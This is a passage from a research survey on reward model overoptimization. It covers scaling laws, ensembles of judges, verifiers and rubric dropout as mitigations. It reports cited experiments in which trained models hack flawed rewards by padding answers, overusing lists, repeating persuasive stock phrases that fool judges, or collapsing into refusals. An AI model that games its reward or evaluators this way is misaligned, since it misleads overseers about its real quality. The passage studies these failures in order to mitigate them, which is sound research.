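Larger proxies had smaller values of b under both methods, so the decline came later and was gentler. For best-of-n, a also changed smoothly with proxy size, but for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every size. The trends were roughly logarithmic in the number of parameters.

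More preference data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started at a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence that the point at which the gold score starts to fall depends more on the reward model than on the starting policy. However, the comparison covers only two policies from one model family, both fine-tuned on the same kind of demonstrations.

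The peaks of different methods are harder to compare. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

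Kwa and colleagues proved that independent, light-tailed noise cannot cause the fall in gold reward. If the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the noise only makes optimization less efficient. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

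If that is the cause, fresh labels should delay the decline. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay constant and the distances add up. The peak is then k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. Gao and colleagues offer this only as an extrapolation, and it must fail once the stages become very short.

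### The same hump without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the policy on preference pairs. They start from the formula for the KL-regularized optimum with penalty strength β. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + constant.

The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so training can raise this implied reward for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without fitting a reward model first. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does this with a logistic loss. Two related methods are IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss.

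In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using all three methods at seven values of β each. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, performance was best about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined. Each run had only four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peak may have come earlier.

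The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately and moved furthest from its reference policy. The largest deteriorated less, and under IPO it declined little or not at all. The hump is therefore common but not universal among these methods.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which law describes direct alignment.

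These methods also lack the single optimum that KL-regularized reinforcement learning has for a fixed reward. Their loss depends only on answers in the preference data, which are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers, where one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, any policy that does the same minimizes DPO's loss. This includes a policy that splits all its probability between those two and a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which no rater has seen.

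They then trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. Under all three methods, the probability of both sequences fell, and the network moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. The loss leaves open which unseen sequences gain probability, so this depends on the network and the path training takes. Runs with similar humps therefore won't necessarily converge on the same solution.

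There is some evidence that the models changed in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicted the change in its probability. Length explained much more of the change in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger two, and more under a tight KL budget than under a loose one.

### A ceiling set by the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approach the question with a theorem about the largest possible gain. In their model, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M pairwise comparisons, collected without knowing which prompt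 will come up, and may move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The expected gain in gold reward is then at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof derives two upper bounds on the gain and uses the smaller. One comes from the KL budget. Under the base policy, the gold reward of the chosen answer is normally distributed with variance σ². If the policy moves K nats from the base policy, a standard inequality limits the gain in average gold reward to K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

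The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward remains μ. The policy can therefore at best pick the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

For p = 1 and a KL budget too large to limit the gain, the maximum gain is about 4.2σ with 3,000 comparisons and about 5.2σ with 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by less than a quarter. Data becomes the tighter limit once the KL budget exceeds about 8.7 nats with the smaller dataset and 13.3 nats with the larger.

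Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer with a large dataset and budget can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. To do this, the developer compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their complete ranking, and then uses that ranking. The result also holds when raters sometimes make mistakes, and make them more often the closer two answers are in quality.

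Gao and colleagues scaled the gold reward to unit variance, so for normally distributed rewards the bound limits the gain to √2 · d. The best-of-n law's growth in proportion to d at small distances is compatible with this limit, but the reinforcement learning law's infinite initial slope is not.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the achievable gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the gold reward model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 sampled answers each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

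For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results rule out anything like linear growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better. When about a third of the labels were flipped at random, log M fitted the smallest proxy's peaks very slightly better.

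The fit supports the predicted form more than the theorem behind it. The evaluation prompts were new, so almost none of the evaluated answers can have appeared in a comparison. Taken literally, the theorem allows no gain from such answers, because it treats the reward of each answer as independent of all the others. The proxies improved on new prompts because they generalize, and p has to account for that effect. Best-of-8,192 is about 8 nats from the base policy, so with p = 1 the KL budget would be the tighter limit for any dataset above about 1,500 comparisons. For the peaks to keep growing up to 300,000 comparisons, p must be less than about 0.005. Larger datasets had more prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy in these tests. They used best-of-n and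 also reweighted the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning.

The upper bound on the gain rises with K and then stays flat, so it is also consistent with a gold reward that levels off and never declines. The proof that this bound is nearly attainable uses a proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Under the theorem's assumptions, any policy's average gold reward then equals its average proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy harder can never lower the gold reward. In this model, scarce data alone cause a plateau, while a decline requires a reward model whose scores aren't justified by its data, such as one that gives very high scores to answers it has little evidence about.

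The theorem supports a limited form of the threshold claim. Its upper bound covers every way of choosing answers from the same M comparisons, so no penalty or ensemble built on those comparisons can exceed it. New comparisons raise the bound, but slowly. A remedy that makes true quality level off instead of falling is still useful below the bound.

### Curves with other shapes

Later work has found the same rise and fall in true quality in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds it for best-of-n on grade-school mathematics problems with several reward models, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports reward hacking by selection in models that control robots. But an imperfect proxy does not have to produce this curve. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer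 the wrong score but still ranks the answers correctly, so stronger selection on it does not reduce true quality.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out how true reward can change with n in best-of-n sampling. As n grows, the selected answer moves toward the top percentile of proxy score, so the outcome depends on how true reward varies across those percentiles. The paper distinguishes four cases: true reward rises throughout, rises then falls, falls then rises, or falls throughout.

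In one worked example, the true reward at percentile x (from 0 to 1) is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled to a maximum of 1. It rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th. The expected true reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.32 for best-of-80, and 0.03 for best-of-1,000.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers between the 80th and 95th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Expected true reward is then 0.15 for one draw, about 0.50 at n = 8, 0.02 at n = 100 and 0.63 at n = 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true reward turns at most once as proxy score increases. Even then, the curve may not rise at first, because a single random draw can already be past the best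 point.

A developer who watches the curve to decide when to stop can't rely on its current direction, because with more selection, quality may recover after a fall or drop again after a rise.

One would expect true quality to decline from the start when the proxy contains nothing about the task. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with GRPO. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was correct. Accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose. These figures come from 84 questions and one seed, and accuracy may have risen briefly before step 15. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50% to 7%.

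Only 11% of the final model's responses had a properly formatted answer, down from 90%, and this drop accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and the experiment cut every response off at 256 tokens. Because the reward favored length beyond that limit, responses grew until they filled the available space, and the answer may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate this from a learned tendency not to commit to an answer. The trained model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, but that is too few questions to show whether its legal ability had changed.

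### Different algorithms under the same flawed reward

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward fixed and varies the algorithm used to train Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text. The models' task is to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. In a deliberately extreme test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, so the best policy was to give that phrase every time.

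They compared three algorithms that score each response relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses and does not divide. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with separate limits on how far one update may raise or lower a response's probability. They then used a larger model to judge what share of the trained models' outputs were reward hacking.

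GRPO's share ranged from 48% to 53% across model sizes, and RLOO's from 67% to 68%. DAPO's share fell from 67.2% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. DAPO was therefore about as vulnerable as RLOO at the smallest size and slightly more resistant than GRPO at the largest, so a ranking of algorithms from one model size may not hold at another.

These differences do not show that the algorithms were converging on different solutions. The reward has one best output, and in the smallest model RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so at least part of the gap may be a difference in speed. Comparing the algorithms at equal proxy reward, or after much longer training, would help to show whether their solutions also differ. Even a model that had collapsed into always refusing would be right about the risky questions, so its hacking share would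 presumably stay below 100%.

Changing the reward had a clearer effect on the outcome of training. With a reward that checked only the form of the output and favored refusal, the 2-billion-parameter model's quality fell steadily, by about one point on a ten-point scale, while its reward rose. When the reward also compared responses with reference answers, average quality improved at every size from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Adding points for mentioning visual details, checked by keyword, then made hacking more common again. Models could earn those points by naming objects without using the image, whereas under the form-only reward the main failure was refusing harmless questions.

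### What a shared curve implies about the end state

Under best-of-n, the quality curve depends only on the average true reward at each percentile of the proxy score. Two reward models can therefore have matching curves at every n, even if at high n one selects padded answers and the other selects refusals. This happens when the gold reward rates both kinds of answer equally low and the two models agree closely enough on lower-scoring answers. The fabricating and deflecting policies that Wang and colleagues trained come close to this case.

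Two optimizers can also reach the same bad answer with true quality declining at different points. Suppose one starting model produces the answer that a flawed proxy scores highest once in 100 draws, and another produces it once in 10,000. Best-of-n has a 63% chance of picking that answer at n = 100 with the first model and at n = 10,000 with the second, so true quality declines at a much larger n for the second model.

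The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in the average over many questions, which hides further differences. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a tornado, which scored −0.34. The next answer selected was a bore hole, at 0.27, followed by a pothole, at 0.55, when n reached 30,000. For this question, the highest gold score came at the largest n.

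For a given method and proxy, the fitted curves can still help a developer use measurements at low pressure to estimate where quality will peak and how much a better reward model would add. Testing for a shared end state instead requires running several training recipes well past their peaks and comparing the resulting models' answers to the same prompts.

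## Experiments that test whether mitigations survive stronger optimization

Few experiments continue optimization long enough, both with and without a mitigation, to settle the threshold claim. Most use a fixed number of training steps or search candidates, so a mitigation that appears to remove the fall in gold reward may only have moved it beyond the range tested.

### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence, the runs all lay on one curve. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it, much as stopping training early would.

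The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. This fits the theory, since the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy no further from the reference. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

When true quality is plotted against KL divergence, the penalty did not delay the peak, raise it or prevent the fall after it. When quality is plotted against training steps, the penalty can prevent the fall, because the policy settles at some distance from the reference and further training doesn't move it farther away. The developer still needs some measure of true quality to choose a β that makes the policy settle near the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. The algorithm they used, PPO (proximal policy optimization), also limits how far each update can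 move the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to restrain overoptimization better than the KL penalty did, and they don't know why.

The GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize the squared length of the gradient of average proxy reward, which steers training away from sharp peaks where a small change in the weights changes the reward a lot. They reason that true quality should vary gradually between similar answers, so a proxy that scores two similar answers very differently must have the difference wrong.

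Penalizing the gradient worked better than a KL penalty with learned reward models, rule-based math rewards and language-model judges. In one run without the gradient penalty, a model with half a billion parameters learned to fool a judge on grade-school math, and the gradient grew as true accuracy collapsed. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse. However, the supporting proof assumes continuous actions, while text is discrete, and it does not rule out training settling in a flat region where the proxy is wrong. Padded answers might lie in such a region, since adding a paragraph to an already long answer may barely change its score.

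### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, so that a policy can't succeed by exploiting the mistakes of just one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report the most favorable results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

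The experiments combined the five reward models' scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the scores. If one model overrates an answer by ten points, the mean rises by two, but the minimum is unaffected as long as another model scores the answer correctly.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates (about 8.4 nats of KL divergence), gold reward never declined when the ensemble combined its models' scores by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance. It did decline when the ensemble used the mean alone and the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than a typical single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. These gains include both any increase in peak gold reward and the decline that the ensembles avoided.

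Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, using the ensemble's minimum or penalizing its variance reduced the fall in gold reward but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to these ensemble methods removed the fall with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to avoid the fall, and that penalty significantly lowered the gold reward it achieved.

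In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and which sample of the pretraining text they saw. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

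This design separates variety due to pretraining from variety due to fine-tuning. The members of a pretraining ensemble come from five different pretraining runs, while the members of a fine-tuning ensemble, like those in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, share one pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning.

The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay consistent with their source. On held-out data similar to their training data, the 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the first two tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Similar accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor predictor of which answers optimization will select.

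A larger T5 reward model compared Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n with summaries from the unoptimized policy. With the largest reward models tested, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble. The search covered at most 64 candidates, or about 3.2 nats, far fewer than Coste and colleagues used.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran reinforcement learning roughly to convergence at each of several KL penalties. Coste and colleagues had measured scores during a run, when the policy may not yet have reached the highest proxy reward available at that KL divergence. Pretraining ensembles gave more gold reward at a given divergence, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty alone did not. Scores from the larger T5 model used as an evaluator still fell at high divergence in many runs with fine-tuning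 ensembles, but with pretraining ensembles they fell only when the members were of the smallest size. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, revealed more reward hacking. The T5 evaluator was trained on the same data as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors.

### The hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific patterns that the policies had learned. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were in list format. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about half for policies trained against three of the five individual reward models and for the policy trained against the pretraining ensemble. With the ensemble, Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers,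 which left fewer opportunities for factual errors.

The ensemble failed to prevent these habits because all its members rewarded them. For example, raters slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths the raters had never seen. Disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning about answers close to the training data, but the members can all make the same mistake on answers far from it.

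In these runs, changing the pretraining seed often did not lead a policy to a different degenerate solution. But the reward models shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a set of human preferences, so this is convergence across a narrow range of training recipes.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried evaluators from different developers in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school math problems without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond this, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with repetitions of the final answer and phrases such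 as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer."

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve, which they label RLME-Crowd, became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had again found formulaic arguments that most evaluators accepted. They didn't test taking the minimum reward or penalizing variance, which had worked better than the mean for Coste and colleagues. Taking the minimum would help only if at least one evaluator reliably rejected the formula.

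### Why extra judges soon stop helping

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) work out how much protection a group of judges gives when their errors are correlated. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is then

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

Independent judges would give σ²/J. The group therefore does the work of

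J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This is the effective number of judges, and it can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.6, five judges count as 1.47, a hundred count as 1.66, and no number counts as more than 1.67. Two judges with a correlation of 0.2 also count as 1.67, so they are worth as much as an unlimited supply at 0.6.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose each judge's error is c + u, where c is the same for all judges and u is independent from judge to judge. Averaging over J judges leaves an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J, so adding judges reduces only the second term.

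To connect this to optimization pressure, Afrin and Shihab consider a search that draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the errors are light-tailed (sub-Gaussian, with a variance bound that matches their actual variance), the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

σ · √( 2 · log K / J_eff ),

plus any constant offset for the prompt. The formula has the same form as Aouad and colleagues' limit for a KL budget, with log K in place of the budget and σ²/J_eff in place of σ². The loss of true quality relative to the best candidate in the search is at most twice the square-root term.

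The bound stays the same when log K grows in proportion to J_eff, so the effective number of judges acts as an exponent on the number of candidates. For ρ = 0.6, the next table shows how many candidates a group of judges can search before its bound reaches that of a single judge searching 100.

| Judges | Effective number | Candidates at the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.25 | about 320 |
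| 5 | 1.47 | about 870 |
| 100 | 1.66 | about 2,050 |
| No limit | 1.67 | about 2,150 |

By this measure, adding judges raises the search pressure the system can withstand, measured in log K, by a fixed factor. The benefit persists at high pressure, but a search that keeps growing will eventually exceed the higher limit.

The bound grows slowly with K and does not predict a fall in quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that independent, light-tailed errors cannot cause one. The collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw must therefore have a further cause, such as a policy that moves toward answers where the shared error is large. Afrin and Shihab extend their theorem to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centered on zero at every step. They note that this condition can fail in policy training. Their account explains why averaging left the shared weakness in place,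 but not when accuracy would collapse.

They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal a shared error. If a quantity h averages zero over the answers to a prompt, adding h to the true quality of every answer and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if every judge gives lists two extra points, the scores are the same whether lists are two points better or every judge overrates them by two points. Disagreement among judges reflects only u, so it can be low even when the shared error c is large.

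Finding the shared error therefore requires outside evidence about quality, and that evidence has errors too. If a researcher uses one stronger judge as the standard, that judge's random errors show up in every estimated judge error and look like a shared mistake. In Afrin and Shihab's own audit, four judges had an effective number of about 1.5, but the errors were measured against another learned judge, so the true figure may be higher.

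In a second audit, they used math problems with known answers and selected among up to 32 candidates. Groups of five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean at choosing correct answers. However, the test may have been too weak to detect the advantage that Coste and colleagues found, because it used so few candidates and a generator that solved only 3% of the problems.

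### Giving the evaluator correct answers

Rentschler and Roberts supplied outside evidence by including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the training problems. When they did this for 10% of problems, accuracy remained stable through the extended training that had otherwise led to collapse. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

Their update rule may help explain why so few answers were enough. It works like GRPO with six solutions per problem, but does not rescale the differences in reward. Once a persuasive formula works, all six solutions may have a "Yes" probability near 1, so their rewards are near zero and the update is small. If the evaluator can see the correct answer and gives a wrong solution a "Yes" probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9 and the update pushes the model strongly away from that solution.

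### An exact verifier and its degraded versions

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. An automatic rule allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. The model explains the decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision regardless of the other features. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of such a set that the model cites.

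They trained a 4-billion-parameter model from the same starting point for 150 steps against the exact verifier and several degraded ones. The true score began at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two seeds, and each score has a standard error of about 0.02.

| Verifier used in training | Defect | True score at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rule | Lacks one part of the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
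| Language-model judge | Reads the citations imperfectly | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% noise | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Decision only | Ignores the cited features | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 |
| 15% noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | Accepts any set that settles the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
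| 30% noise | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |

The exact verifier raised the score to 0.871 on average, and several flawed ones did about as well. The result depended most on how often a verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. The outdated rule gave many wrong scores but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on rankings within a group.

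The failures differed even though every run started from the same model. Under the sufficiency verifier, the average number of cited features rose to 7.5 and 8.6 in the two runs. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, for a true score of about 0.55, but it fully satisfies this verifier. The recall-only verifier uses a different formula but also led to padding, the citing of unnecessary features. With the decision-only verifier, nearly every answer soon earned full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. Noise also lowered the score without causing padding. Thus, two flawed rewards that did not penalize extra citations led to the same degenerate solution, while other flaws led to different failures.

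In ten further runs on a second implementation, training with the sufficiency verifier always ended below training with the exact one, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller. Doubling Phi-3.5-mini's training to 300 steps did not measurably change the gap. Starting from a better-trained version of the same model widened it from 0.017 to 0.087, so a more competent starting model can lose more to a flawed reward.

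### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the judge and its checklist but removes a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each step, scoring all answers to that prompt on the rest. A stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion therefore earns credit only part of the time. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for 600 steps on medical and science questions. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the gold scores on separate benchmarks. Each cell below gives the peak gold score, then the average over steps 400 to 600.

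| Task and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2, 28.2 | 30.9, 29.2 | 31.5, 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9, 23.2 | 28.0, 23.9 | 28.8, 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8, 16.3 | 20.1, 18.0 | 19.8, 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5, 50.4 | 69.4, 56.8 | 69.8, 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2, 41.6 | 62.6, 47.0 | 63.4, 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3, 34.4 | 53.6, 36.8 | 52.3, 37.8 |

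Dropout mostly did not move the peak, but it made the fall in score smaller. For the 8B model on science questions, all three runs peaked near step 200. By step 600, the score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The gap persisted when the researchers extended the 8B runs with no dropout and with 50% dropout to two passes through the data, roughly 900 steps.

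These figures come from single runs, except for the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, which was trained twice. Its late gold score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 7-point gain for the 8B science model is well outside this 3.1-point spread, but many of the smaller gains are not.

Checklists often contain near-duplicates, and one surviving copy is enough to keep rewarding a shortcut. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant that drops similar criteria together removes them half the time. It had higher late gold scores than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4B medical model, reverses if one compares each method's earlier run instead of its later one.

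A more basic limit of dropout is that an answer the training judge passes on every criterion gets full marks whichever criteria remain. If the judge wrongly passes a padded template on all of them, that template is still optimal under dropout. The random omissions can make it harder to learn, but they don't lower its score once the policy has found it.

### What the tests imply for the threshold claim

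| Mitigation | Strongest test | Effect on true quality |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone (Gao and colleagues) | Several strengths, one pair of model sizes | Same curve, earlier stop |
| Minimum or variance-penalized ensemble (Coste and colleagues) | 12,500 candidates; 3,000 steps with a small KL penalty | No fall within the test |
| Pretraining ensemble (Eisenstein and colleagues) | 64 candidates; training to rough convergence | Higher curve, rarer fall, shared hacks remain |
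| Mean of four evaluators (Rentschler and Roberts) | Training far past the accuracy peak | Late collapse remains |
| Correct answers for 10% of problems (Rentschler and Roberts) | The same extended training | No collapse within the test |
| Exact verifier (Arunkumar and colleagues) | 150 steps | Higher final score |
| Random dropping of criteria (*Rubric Dropout*) | 600 steps, about 900 for some 8B runs | Similar peak, smaller fall |

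The threshold claim is most plausible for the mean of four evaluators, whose benefit had disappeared by the end of training. But providing correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept accuracy stable under the same extended training, so not every mitigation failed. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that methods that only recombine or resample the same evaluators' judgments cannot correct an error all the evaluators share. These methods may still be worth using, since developers rarely need to optimize without limit.

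Longer runs could overturn some of the successes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a run in which reward and accuracy rose together early in training. By step 1,000 the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward held at about 0.50, and the run collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum answer length did not prevent the collapse, which recurred at step 1,416. A 150-step test would have missed both the fall in accuracy and the collapse. The experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, in which a language-model judge did no harm, is therefore only weak evidence that such judges are safe. They had checked the judge's rankings on explanations written for the purpose, and a policy trained for thousands more steps might produce kinds of explanation they had not included.

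Some of the failures could also be temporary. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced errors into a verifier and found that moderate random noise slowed learning without significantly changing final performance. Rejecting correct answers because of their format had a similar effect, since the model first learned to avoid the rejected format and then improved. Systematically accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", performance leveled off too low, and when the keyword was "python", it collapsed almost to zero. The runs with 15% and 30% noise in the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues might therefore recover with more training, although their noise was more severe than those rates suggest, because misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of the explanations.

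## Experiments that train models on their own confidence or outputs

Some training methods reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident, without using correct answers or a separate judge. They appeal to developers because reliable answers are expensive and become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. In the closest direct test of the convergence claim, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained one model on one set of math problems with five such rewards and compared how it failed under each.

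### Five rewards that need no labels

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let p_t be the model's probability distribution over all tokens at position t, y_t the token it writes there, and U the distribution that gives every token the same probability.

| Reward | Score for an answer |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final result is the most common among the answers sampled for that problem, otherwise 0 |
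| Self-certainty | Average over positions of KL(U ‖ p_t) |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average over positions of the entropy of p_t |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average over positions of log p_t(y_t) |
| Sequence probability | Product over positions of p_t(y_t) |

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. The last four rewards all favor confidence, but answer length affects them differently. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.35 for a 10-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer. The trajectory-level reward is −0.105 for both.

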